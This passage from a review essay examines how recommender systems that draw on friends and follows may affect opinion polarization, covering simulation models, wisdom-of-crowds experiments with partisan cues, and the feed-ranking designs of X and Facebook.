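This is a loss of variety across the whole population, not only within circles of friends. Each user's choices also became too similar to those of the user the system rated as most like them. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the tyranny of the majority and the echo chamber, which Massa and Avesani described as opposite extremes, may both come from a system that relies too heavily on what it has already learned. They did not measure whether circles became more distinct from one another. Because users' tastes were fixed, the simulation also can't show whether their opinions would change.

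### Averaging over wider circles

Schüepp and colleagues let opinions change as well. Their simulation contains users, who influence one another through a fixed network, and creators, who publish content and gradually adapt it to their audience. In each round a user consumes the content of one creator, whose position is $c$. The user's opinion $u_i$ then becomes

$$u_i(t+1) = \lambda_i u_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\Bigl(a_i u_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}u_j(t) + b_i\,c(t)\Bigr)$$

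This is the Friedkin-Johnsen model with a recommender added. The weight $\lambda_i$ is how firmly the user holds to their initial opinion. The remaining influence is divided among the user's current opinion (weight $a_i$), their friends (weights $w_{ij}$) and the creator (weight $b_i$), and these weights add up to 1.

The recommender chooses a target for each user and offers the five creators closest to it. The target is the average opinion of everyone within $d$ links, including the user:

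$$r_i = \frac{1}{|N_i(d)|}\sum_{j\in N_i(d)} u_j$$

Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.8, her two friends are at 0.9 and 0.5, and their only other friends are at 0.7 and −0.4. With $d=0$ the target is Ana's own opinion, 0.8. With $d=1$ it is 0.73, and with $d=2$ it is 0.5. Everyone within range counts equally, regardless of distance.

The first runs had 600 users and 50 creators, with opinions on two topics scattered evenly between −1 and 1. Users whose opinions were 0.2 apart had a 70% chance of a link, and users whose opinions were 1 apart had a chance of about 1 in 8,000. With $d=0$, users gathered in distinct clusters around creators, and the clusters became sharper over time. This happened because a user moves towards the nearest creator, the creator moves towards the audience, and the same creator then remains the closest match.

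Increasing $d$ reduced both clustering and satisfaction. The best balance was at $d=3$, where clustering had dropped sharply but satisfaction was still high, after both 50 and 500 rounds. At $d=6$, satisfaction was much lower. The advantage of $d=3$ over $d=0$ also held when the system offered users one to four creators instead of five.

Schüepp and colleagues then used a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, with 120 simulated creators and three topics. The Facebook data record friendships but not opinions, so the researchers created a match between the two by dividing the network into 34 communities with an algorithm and giving the members of each community similar opinions. They present the results as pictures of everyone's opinions after 20 rounds, for $d=0$ and $d=3$, and report no clustering or satisfaction scores.

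Several other assumptions help to produce the result. The satisfaction score counts any departure from a user's own opinion as a loss, so the simulation doesn't test whether real users would mind. Recommendations are also very influential. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the single recommended creator has an average weight of 0.5, while a typical user's 11 friends together have about 0.41. When the researchers raised the average number of friends to 21, clustering fell even with $d=0$.

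The number of friends per user is uncertain. The published formula for creating links gives an average of about 43 when there are two topics, and gives the reported 11 only when there are three. If users in the simulation had about 43 friends, those friends had much more influence than the paper implies.

The even scatter of opinions also favours averaging, because the population starts without groups. In the previous section's two-group calculation, averaging over direct friends brought the groups closer but made them more distinct. A recommender with a small $d$ could do the same to its targets in a society that is already divided. The Facebook test does start with groups, so scores for several values of $d$ would have been useful there.

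As $d$ increases, users' targets become more alike. Once $d$ is large enough to reach everybody, all users have the same target and the system offers them the same five creators. The recommended content may then be far from a user's own view without being varied. On the Facebook network, targets could become alike even at small values of $d$, because one user has 1,046 links, which puts each of that user's friends within two links of more than a quarter of the population.

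### When disliked recommendations backfire

*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) found in a simulation that recommendations drawing on friends' tastes made polarization worse. The simulation used the trust networks of Ciao and Epinions, and represented each user by their tastes in 27 or 28 product categories. The recommender scored items by combining the user's own tastes with the average tastes of the people directly linked to that user. Friends did not directly influence one another in the model, so it isolates the effect of the recommender's averaging.

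On Ciao, giving more weight to friends widened the range of categories in each person's recommendations, made linked users more alike, and made the population as a whole more polarized. The measure of polarization was the variance of the distances between all pairs of users, which is high when many pairs are very close and many others are far apart. The paper's discussion section nonetheless lists social information among the things that reduce echo chambers and homogenization, which fits the first result but not the other two.

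The increase in polarization depends on how these simulated users respond. They are more likely to approve of items that suit their existing tastes. Approval moves their tastes towards an item, and disapproval moves their tastes away from it. For a user with tastes $u$ and an item $v$, at one setting of the model's confirmation bias, the average change is

$$\Delta u = \eta\,(v\cdot u)\,v$$

where $\eta$ is the speed of change. The product $v\cdot u$ is positive for items the user leans towards and negative for items the user leans against. The first kind of item therefore strengthens a liking, and the second kind strengthens a dislike. If Ana mildly dislikes horror films and her friends love them, a social recommender will show her more horror films and she will end up disliking them more. In Schüepp and colleagues' model, the same recommendations would move her towards her friends' taste.

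Tang, Huang and Sang also tried giving less weight to friends with extreme tastes. This reduced their measure of polarization by 10% on Ciao and 13% on Epinions, and reduced recommendation accuracy by 8% and 5%. But the formula as printed also divides the friends' contribution by the number of friends, which averages about 15 on Ciao. Some of the drop in polarization may therefore come from giving all friends less weight, rather than from favoring moderate ones.

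### People who ignore distant opinions

People may also ignore opposing views instead of moving toward or away from them. In a bounded-confidence model, people average only the opinions within some distance of their own.

Suppose four people with opinions of −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 are all friends, and each ignores any opinion more than 0.45 away from their own. The first two listen only to each other and settle at −0.6, and the other two settle at 0.6. Under DeGroot's model, all four would have agreed on 0. The limit on influence creates two lasting camps even though the network has no divisions. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, the title of a study by Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), suggests that this division gets worse if a platform also makes like-minded people more likely to meet.

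Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, combined bounded confidence with a network that users can change. Their 500 simulated users start with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1, and each follows about 15 others chosen at random. In every round, a user sees posts from the accounts they follow, along with up to ten recommended posts. If $n_i$ of these posts express opinions $\tau$ within 0.45 of the user's own opinion $x_i$, the user moves to

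$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \frac{\alpha}{n_i}\sum_{\tau}\bigl(\tau-x_i(t)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly people change their minds. With probability $q$, the user also unfollows someone whose post was too distant and follows the author of an agreeable recommended post. The researchers tried 1,024 combinations of settings and ran each one 36 times.

The study compared two recommenders. One shows the posts whose opinions are closest to the user's. The other, a social recommender, shows recent posts by the people who share the most neighbours with the user.

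Either the network or the opinions may split first, depending largely on whether people change their minds faster than they change whom they follow. In two runs with random recommendations and the same rate of unfollowing, opinions split first when $\alpha$ was 0.05, and the network split first when $\alpha$ was 0.005.

The choice of recommender mattered most for the order when the two speeds were similar. Opinion-matched posts then tended to segregate the network first, since people could find like-minded accounts to follow before their own opinions had moved much. With recommendation by shared neighbours, opinions more often polarized before the network segregated. (In some runs where people changed their minds much faster than they changed their follows, opinion-matched posts had the opposite effect on the order.)

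Zhao and colleagues conclude that opinion-matched recommendation delays polarization but eventually makes it more intense. They base the second claim mainly on a count of closed triads, in which one person follows two others, one of whom follows the other. Under opinion-matched recommendation, runs that segregated first ended with 123% more closed triads than runs that polarized first. With recommendation by shared neighbours, the difference was only 17%. Closed triads indicate tightly knit groups, but they don't measure how far apart the groups' opinions are.

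Without reposting, even the runs that segregated first almost always ended in consensus. Among all runs that ended in consensus, opinion-matched recommendation also tended to reduce temporary polarization.

The social recommender's effect on opinions seems to have been modest. In a separate check at one combination of settings, Zhao and colleagues compared it with random recommendation, running each 100 times. The social recommender produced 60% more closed triads, meaning tighter circles of friends, but the other measures, including how divided opinions were, hardly differed.

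In this model, polarization means that the middle of the opinion range empties. People only move towards opinions that somebody already holds, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. Zhao and colleagues describe an idealized divided society with two camps at −0.5 and 0.5. If both camps are tight, opinion spread is about 0.25, lower than the 0.33 of the even distribution at the start, even though group separation is very high. The tolerance also matters, and the researchers chose 0.45 because populations in this model tend to split in two when it is around 0.4.

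### What reposting does

Reposting can spread an opinion to people whom its holders could not reach themselves. Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.1, Ben's is 0.4 and Carla's is 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.45, Ana listens to Ben but not to Carla, while Ben listens to both. If Ben reposts something by Carla, Ana sees an opinion 0.6 away from her own, ignores it, and may unfollow Ben, although she and Ben mostly agree.

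In Zhao and colleagues' runs that segregated first, people switched whom they followed 34% more often with reposting than without it. Reposting also changed many outcomes from consensus to polarization. The typical change in opinion became smaller but much more uneven, and the researchers think this left clusters of people stuck before they could reach a common view. Reposting had little effect on runs that polarized first.

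Reposting can also bring opinions together in small steps, as when Carla influences Ben and Ben then influences Ana. In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues illustrate, adding some reposting to random recommendations caused two camps to merge after a long time. In their main results, reposting divided people more often than it united them, but only on the segregation-first path.

*The Polarization Paradox* (Campbell, Leister and colleagues, 2025) models people and content as left, middle or right, and assumes that people selectively forward content that suits their own leaning. Even before anyone's opinion changes, this can leave only centrist content or only extreme content in circulation, depending partly on how common each type is.

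### Suggesting new friends

Link recommenders often suggest people who share many friends with the user. It is easy to assume that this always adds links within groups, but the arithmetic is less simple. Take two groups of 500 people in which everyone has 16 friends in their own group and 4 in the other, as in the two-group calculation, and suppose that friendships are otherwise random. A friend of a friend is in one's own group if both links stay within groups or if both cross between them, which happens with probability

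$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A friend of a friend is less likely to be in the user's own group than an existing friend is, since 80% of existing friends are. Suggesting friends of friends at random would therefore make the network slightly less segregated. But a recommender usually ranks its suggestions, and about 88% of people with at least three friends in common with the user are in the user's own group. Choosing from the top of the ranking turns a weak tendency to suggest people from the same group into a strong one, much as it did with red and blue books.

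Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, simulated recommenders that favour people with many shared neighbours. These recommenders created networks with well-defined communities, which increased polarization even when nobody chose or dropped friends because of their opinions. Linking people with few shared neighbours moderated opinions in a population where some people move towards outsiders' views and others move away from them.

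Shared-neighbour recommendation had only a small effect in Zhao and colleagues' check, where users already select agreeable accounts and drop disagreeable ones, so the network becomes segregated whichever recommender they use. In a population that makes no such choices, the recommender's bias towards shared neighbours can have a larger effect on the network.

Results from an even simpler model, the adaptive voter model, are consistent with those of Santos and colleagues. People in this model typically hold one of two opinions, and someone who disagrees with a neighbour either copies that neighbour's opinion or replaces the link. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) compares two rules for replacing it. One lets people connect to anyone who shares their opinion, while the other limits them to friends of friends who share it. The second rule, which imitates friend suggestions,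 led to more polarization and broke the network into many small, disconnected pieces instead of the usual two. Both rules connect people only to those who agree with them, so the extra polarization comes from limiting the search to friends of friends.

The effect of link recommenders can depend on the starting network. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) generated artificial networks that varied in homophily and in how divided they were into communities. Link recommenders strengthened echo chambers when homophily was high but the network had not yet split into communities. If the network had already split, the recommenders had a negligible effect on echo chambers or even weakened them.

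One possible reason is that a recommender has hardly any cross-group links left to replace when 99% of people's friends are in their own group. By the friend-of-a-friend calculation, about 98% of their friends' friends are then in that group too. Cinus and colleagues' results held under two very different models of how opinions change.

*Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet, 2021) started from real Twitter networks and let them evolve under several well-known recommenders while opinions followed DeGroot's model. The results were again mixed, with some recommenders increasing polarization and others reducing it.

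*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation of this kind in which the outcome depended on biased assimilation. Without it, some recommenders lowered polarization and others raised it slightly. When it was strong, polarization rose under every recommender, but less than when the network stayed fixed. The recommenders had introduced people to a wider range of contacts than they already had. A recommender can therefore slow polarization even as polarization rises, and a study without a comparison group would miss this.

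Some researchers now want to design link recommendations that take polarization into account. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) consider similarity of opinion and shared neighbours together, rather than as alternatives.

### Which assumption decides the direction

The table sets the main simulations' assumptions beside their results. "Radius" is how far along the network the recommender looks.

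| Simulation | Links | Influence on opinions or tastes | Radius | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues, social filtering | Fixed | None | One link | Overlap in choices | Population more alike than ideal |
| Schüepp and colleagues | Fixed | Unbounded, always towards what people see | 0 to 6 links | Clustering score | Less clustering as the radius grows |
| Tang, Huang and Sang | Fixed | Unbounded, away from disliked items | One link | Distances between linked users and between all pairs | Linked users more alike, population more polarized |
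| Zhao and colleagues, opinion-matched | Changing | Bounded at 0.45 | Does not use links | Order of segregation and polarization | Network tends to segregate first |
| Zhao and colleagues, shared neighbours | Changing | Bounded at 0.45 | Two links | Order of segregation and polarization | Opinions tend to polarize first |
| Santos and colleagues | Changing | Some people converge and others move away, in one version | Two links | Polarization of opinions | More polarization when links favour shared neighbours |
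| *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* | Changing | Copying a neighbour | Two links | Final polarization, number of separate pieces | More polarization and more pieces |

Polarization in these simulations depends more on what people do when they see something they disagree with than on the radius or whether links can change. Neither of the last two determines whether polarization rises. For example, it rose in some simulations with fixed links and in some with changing ones.

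Showing people posts from the other camp can reduce polarization, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on how they respond. Suppose two camps hold opinions of 0.6 and −0.6, a gap of 1.2, and the recommender shows everyone a post from the other camp. If people move a tenth of the way towards the opinion they see, the gap shrinks to 0.96. If they ignore opinions more than 0.45 away from their own, it stays at 1.2. If they move the same distance in the opposite direction, it grows to 1.44. A post from their own camp would leave the gap unchanged in all three cases.

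*Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* reports that Mäs and Bischofberger similarly concluded that whether personalization in general polarizes people depends largely on the model of opinion change. The other assumptions matter mainly in combination with this one. If people move towards the views they see, a wider radius reduces polarization by bringing in views from outside their circle, and unfollowing increases it by removing those views. If opposing views repel people, a wider radius could increase polarization, and separating the camps could even keep the gap between them from growing.

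*Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks* describes a simulation in which personalized recommendations had a small but significant polarizing effect even on rational users, who updated their beliefs as ideal Bayesian reasoners would.

*Consensus or conflict*, a review of studies of recommenders and polarization, finds that the most direct evidence is about what recommenders show people. Evidence that this exposure and people's behaviour reinforce each other over time is less direct and less consistent, and evidence about changes in attitudes is weaker still.

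## Experiments in which people see their neighbours' judgements

The simulations reach different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people respond to views unlike their own. Researchers can measure that response, but according to the survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), they have not checked most of these models against data from real people. In the experiments closest to neighbour averaging, people answer a question with a number, see what others answered, often as an average, and then answer again.

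### How far people move towards an average

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times, in private, and earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's average, all 12 estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

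When students saw other people's answers, their own converged, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. In a group of 12, it is most central when six estimates lie on each side of it. Social information reduced the number of estimates on the smaller side by about one. The students nonetheless became more confident.

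If people's guesses move closer together while the error of the group's average stays the same, individuals become more accurate on average. This is because the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 130, for an average of 90. If they all move four fifths of the way to that average, their guesses become 84, 88 and 98. The average is still 10 too low, and the truth is now outside the range of guesses, but the average squared error has fallen from 967 to 135. Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, makes this argument and cites Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data, which found that individual errors had fallen.

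A larger experiment, which the dissertation also covers, varied the structure of the network. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40. They asked questions such as how many sweets were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd wore hats, and paid people for accuracy. Each person answered each question three times. In 13 decentralized groups, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours. In 13 centralized groups, one person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. In eight control groups, people did not see anyone else's answers.

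In the decentralized groups, the standard deviation of answers fell by 43% between the first and third answers, and individual error fell by 23%. In the control groups, both fell by only 3%. The error of the group's average answer fell in 12 of the 13 decentralized groups, by about 10% overall, and did not change significantly in the control groups.

The data also give a value for $\eta$, the fraction of the way that a person moves towards the average of what they see. In the first revision, 83.5% of answers lay between the person's previous answer and the neighbours' average, or exactly on one of them. The people who gave these answers moved 37% of the way on average, including about a fifth who did not move at all. In the second revision, the figures were 81% and 26%. DeGroot's model therefore describes most people's behaviour on this kind of question reasonably well.

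Only 7.5% of first revisions moved away from the neighbours' average, and another 9% went past it. (A caption in the paper's supplement swaps these two labels, which contradicts the formula it uses.) Some of the people who moved away may have reconsidered on their own, since people in the control groups changed their answers too.

### Why some groups become more accurate

If everyone in a decentralized group moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours' average, the group's average would hardly change. It improved because people with larger errors tended to move further, even when Becker and colleagues controlled for how far each person started from that neighbours' average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 50. If both move 30% of the way towards each other, their average stays at 70. If the first moves 20% of the way and the second moves 50%, they end at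 82 and 70, and their average rises to 76.

This did not help the centralized groups, because their result depended on one randomly chosen person's first answer. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Someone who was accurate on one question was hardly more likely to be accurate on another, so putting the best performer at the centre would not have solved the problem. Follower networks, in which a few accounts reach millions of people, resemble the centralized groups more than they resemble groups where everybody has four neighbours.

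The Zurich groups had no central person, so network structure can't explain why their collective estimates didn't improve. Becker argues that the study was too small to detect an improvement of this size. The distribution of first guesses also matters. For the murders question, the true figure was 198 and the median first guess was 170, but a few very high guesses raised the average to 838. A student who guessed 170 and then moved 37% of the way to 838 would have ended at 417, much further from the true figure. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four datasets covering 2,885 people and finds that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of the network's centralization and the initial estimates.

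The improvement in individual accuracy seems more robust. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed a proportion three times. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, so nearly all the improvement came from the first look at other people's answers.

The improvement in group averages requires accurate people to be more stubborn than inaccurate ones, and they aren't always. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* calls a question tricky if people are likely to answer it confidently but wrongly, and reports that groups' eventual accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Most of the learning came from people who were willing to admit they were undecided. Many disputed political claims are probably tricky in this sense.

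### Partisans who see only their own side

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola tested echo chambers by putting people into groups of only Democrats or only Republicans. They asked factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama, and let participants revise their answers after seeing the average answer of others in their group. According to George Washington University's press release about the study, *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. Beliefs also became more similar between the parties, although neither party saw the other's answers.

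Two groups that never communicate will move closer only if something shifts both towards the same figure, which here was presumably the correct one. If the least accurate people in each party move furthest, both parties' averages shift towards that figure.

The parties could still have become easier to tell apart, as in the earlier two-group calculation. If the gap between their averages shrank by 10% while the variation inside each party shrank by 43%, the same reduction as in the decentralized groups that counted sweets, group separation would have risen by 58%.

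The result counts against a simple version of the echo-chamber theory, in which people who hear only from their own side become more extreme. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* reports that a model based on group polarization had predicted the opposite. But the participants saw only a number, without arguments or angry posts, and Becker noted that they were motivated to be accurate.

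### Adding party labels

Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, put liberals and conservatives in the same networks and varied how obvious the politics were. They asked 2,400 people to use a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice to forecast the amount in 2025. The correct answer was below the graph's last point. Across all the data, including some additional trials, 74% of liberals and 61% of conservatives got the direction right at first.

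Each network had 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, and everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours before revising their own. In 12 networks, they saw only this average. In another 12, the Democratic and Republican party logos appeared below the average, and in 12 more, participants also saw their neighbours' political ideology. Control groups revised their answers alone.

In the networks without political cues, 88% of conservatives had the direction right by their third answer, and the difference between liberals and conservatives disappeared. With logos or ideology labels, Guilbeault and colleagues found significantly less learning, and the difference persisted.

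The cues had less effect on the accuracy of people's forecasts. The table shows how much the average error fell between the first and third answers, in millions of square kilometres.

| What people saw | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Neighbours' average | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Neighbours' average and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Neighbours' average and neighbours' ideology | 0.57 | 0.58 |

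Conservatives' errors fell by almost exactly the same amount in all three kinds of network. Guilbeault and colleagues emphasize that the improvement over the control groups was significant without cues (P = 0.05) but not with either kind of cue (P = 0.12). That comparison does not show that the cues themselves had an effect, particularly when the improvements are so similar. For liberals, the largest reduction came with ideology labels. (One unusual network lowered the figure for liberals without cues, where the median reduction was 0.35.)

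Both sets of results can be right, because a forecast can improve a great deal and still have the wrong direction. Among conservatives who began with the wrong direction, those in networks without cues lowered their forecasts by 0.45 million square kilometres more than the control groups did. The corresponding differences in networks with cues were not significant. Still, the evidence that a logo stops people learning from each other depends heavily on measuring whether forecasts have the right direction instead of how far they are from the correct value.

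Guilbeault and colleagues also ran five networks of only conservatives and five of only liberals, without political cues. The liberals did better than liberals who revised alone. The conservatives went from 59% correct to 71%, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement. But with only five networks, an exact two-sided version of their test cannot give a P value below 0.0625, even if every network improves. The result is therefore compatible with the 2019 finding that partisans can learn from their own side. The conservatives learned more in mixed networks, where 17 percentage points more of them reached the right answer.

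Labels can also affect learning about subjects unrelated to politics. In *Epistemic spillovers*, people categorized invented objects called "blaps" and could get help from others whose political views they knew. They preferred to hear from those who shared their politics, and followed those people's advice more, because they wrongly believed them to be better at the task. People may similarly favour recommendations that carry a friend's name, regardless of what the friend knows about the subject.

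### Averages, separate answers and popularity counts

An average gives all neighbours equal weight and hides who said what. When people see each answer separately, they can choose whom to believe. If a conservative sees two forecasts above the last point on the graph and two equally far below it, the average is at that point. But someone who trusts only the two higher forecasts has no reason to lower their own.

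Guilbeault and colleagues tested this situation with 677 more people, who saw four answers as well as their average. Software generated the answers, placing two from supposed conservatives above the last point and two from supposed liberals below it. Significantly more conservatives switched to the correct direction than to the wrong one when the answers had no ideology labels, but the difference was not significant when labels were shown. Liberals improved with or without labels. The researchers do not report directly testing whether the labels changed the effect on conservatives, so this is only weak evidence that labels prevented learning.

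When answers are anonymous, it seems to matter less whether people see every estimate or only the average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared the two and found similar gains in accuracy. In the Zurich experiment, however, the truth moved further towards the edge of the group's range of estimates when students saw only the average. An average also allows one person to influence everyone. A few students typed absurdly large numbers to see how far they could move it, and Lorenz and colleagues had to remove those answers from their analysis.

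Most feeds show likes and shares rather than averages or numerical estimates. A like or a share is closer to a yes-or-no judgement, which may remove useful information, because a person who is 55% sure and one who is 95% sure look the same if both just click "true". In *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), Democrats and Republicans judged whether news was true and then saw their peers' judgements. Republicans were initially more likely to trust online content, and this gap persisted when people exchanged yes-or-no answers but shrank significantly when they exchanged probabilities.

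Popularity counts are closer to what a recommender shows. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which 14,341 people visited an online music market, where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some people saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts made successful songs more dominant and success harder to predict, since a song could be a hit in one world and fail in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but according to Lorenz and colleagues' summary, almost any song of average quality could become a hit.

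Participants were randomly assigned to worlds, so tastes were initially about the same in each. But choices diverged between worlds because early downloads attracted later ones. Circles of friends who see mainly each other's choices might grow apart similarly, even without homophily. However, the download counts covered everyone in a world, while real circles of friends overlap. Inequality in songs' popularity is also different from polarization between people, and the experiment measured downloads, not whether people came to like different music.

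### Why facts may differ from political identity

The main contrary evidence on politics comes from a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly and paid a randomly chosen group of them to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative on a range of policy questions. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

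This study differs in almost every respect from the climate experiment, in which contact with the other side helped. In the climate experiment, people saw a single number from peers and answered a question with a correct answer. Bail and colleagues showed people hundreds of posts, mostly from public figures with obvious loyalties, and asked them about their own political positions. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain why the results seem to conflict. The results don't show that people who move towards the other side's estimates on one occasion will move away from its views on another. And because the posts came mostly from public figures, the result may not apply to a friend or colleague who votes differently.

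The incentives also differ from those in ordinary political life. In most of the estimation experiments, wrong answers cost participants money, and they could change their answers without anyone else knowing who had done so. Outside the experiments, a person gains little by being right about sea ice, but may lose standing among friends by agreeing with the other party. Becker distinguishes informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where they conform to avoid disapproval. He describes a 1955 experiment in which Deutsch and Gerard found much weaker conformity when people answered anonymously than when they could see each other. The anonymous experiments may therefore underestimate the pressure to agree within a circle of friends.

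Even a corrected fact may leave political attitudes unchanged. Guilbeault and colleagues could not identify any long-term effect on participants' beliefs about climate change, and they tested only one question. Their favourable result depended on a network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?*, Centola limits the claim to "egalitarian social networks, in which no individual is more powerful than another".

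The parties probably converged in the 2019 study because the questions had correct answers. When Democrats and Republicans separately estimate the change in unemployment, both averages can move towards the correct figure, because people who know more tend to revise their estimates less. Questions about values, such as how generous unemployment benefits should be, have no correct answer, so averaging within each party could simply bring its members closer to the position their party already held.

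## What has been observed on platforms that recommend through friends and follows

In the estimation experiments, researchers decided who saw whose answers. On a platform, people pick their friends, software ranks what those friends post, and people click on some of it. Researchers with access to a platform's records can track news stories through these steps. Those without access can create accounts and observe what the software shows those accounts. Platforms keep changing, and today's feeds contain much less from friends than those in the best-known studies.

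### How much of a feed still comes from friends

At its antitrust trial in 2025, Meta reported that friends' posts took up 17% of the time people spent on Facebook, down from 22% two years earlier, and 7% on Instagram, down from 11%. Judge James Boasberg, who ruled in Meta's favour that November, found that people spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, and that more and more of these videos came from accounts they had no connection to.

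Meta had a reason to emphasize these numbers, since it was arguing that it competes with TikTok. Shares of time also understate how many friends' posts people see, because a photo takes a second to look at and a video may take a minute. And friends can affect which strangers' videos a person is shown, as in Meta's ConnectionMind.

X publishes the code for its main feed, For You. According to the description X (2026) released in May, a program called Thunder fetches recent posts from the accounts a user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose lists have the largest inner product with the user's. The system then ranks posts from both sources together.

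*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the weights X uses in this ranking, which it published in August. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a post, and the post's score is the weighted sum of those probabilities. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Clicking "not interested" has a weight of −43.2 and reporting the post −234. The negative weights are so large because these actions are rare. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not counts, so one actual report doesn't cancel 468 likes.

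Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of clicking "not interested", and would do nothing else. The score is

$$0.5\times0.10 + 5\times0.01 - 43.2\times0.001 = 0.0568$$

X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so if Ana doesn't follow the author, the post's score drops to 0.0426. A stranger's post must start with a score one third higher to rank level with a post from someone she follows. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and rearranges the feed to keep similar posts apart.

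Ana's follows determine which posts Thunder fetches and which are exempt from the 25% reduction, while the predictions depend on her own past behaviour. None of these steps averages her friends' tastes. SimClusters, another tool X uses to find strangers' posts, uses the follow graph, but it works with communities of accounts that have overlapping followers, and some of these communities have millions of members.

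Friends' choices used to have a more direct role. In *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), the company's engineers wrote that about 15% of posts in the feed came from searching the network of follows and engagements, for example to find posts recently liked by people the user follows. X's description from May 2026 lists no such source. The engineers also wrote that about half the posts in the feed, on average, came from followed accounts, whereas the newer code sets no fixed share.

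X has, however, been giving more weight to mutual follows. In July 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X had begun to prioritize posts from people who follow each other, and *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) described a similar boost for replies. The most recent account, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, is unofficial and covers a release after 24 November. It is by Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model and puts the weight of a reply between mutual followers at 20, about 28 times that of a like. Mick also reports that, from accounts people don't follow, the feed shows only original posts, so an account's replies and reposts can reach only its followers' feeds.

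X mostly uses the social graph to find candidate posts and to favour some of them, and neighbour aggregation in the strict sense plays little part in the ranking. Reposts are a partial exception, because they let the people Ana follows put strangers' posts in front of her.

### News on its way from friends to readers

Facebook's feed in 2014 was much closer to a pure friends' feed. Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, all Facebook employees, studied it in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015). Their data covered 10.1 million US users who had declared themselves liberal or conservative on their profiles, and six months of links to stories about politics and national or world affairs. They classified each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it. A story was cross-cutting for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it.

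The table shows what percentage of the news was cross-cutting at each stage.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by users picked at random | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the person's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Appeared in the person's feed | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Clicked on | 21.5% | 29.8% |

The first two rows are Bakshy and colleagues' figures. The other two are calculated from their estimates of how much each later stage removed. Ranking made cross-cutting stories 8% less likely to appear than agreeable ones for liberals, and 5% less likely for conservatives. Liberals were then 6% less likely to click on the cross-cutting stories in their feeds than on the agreeable ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

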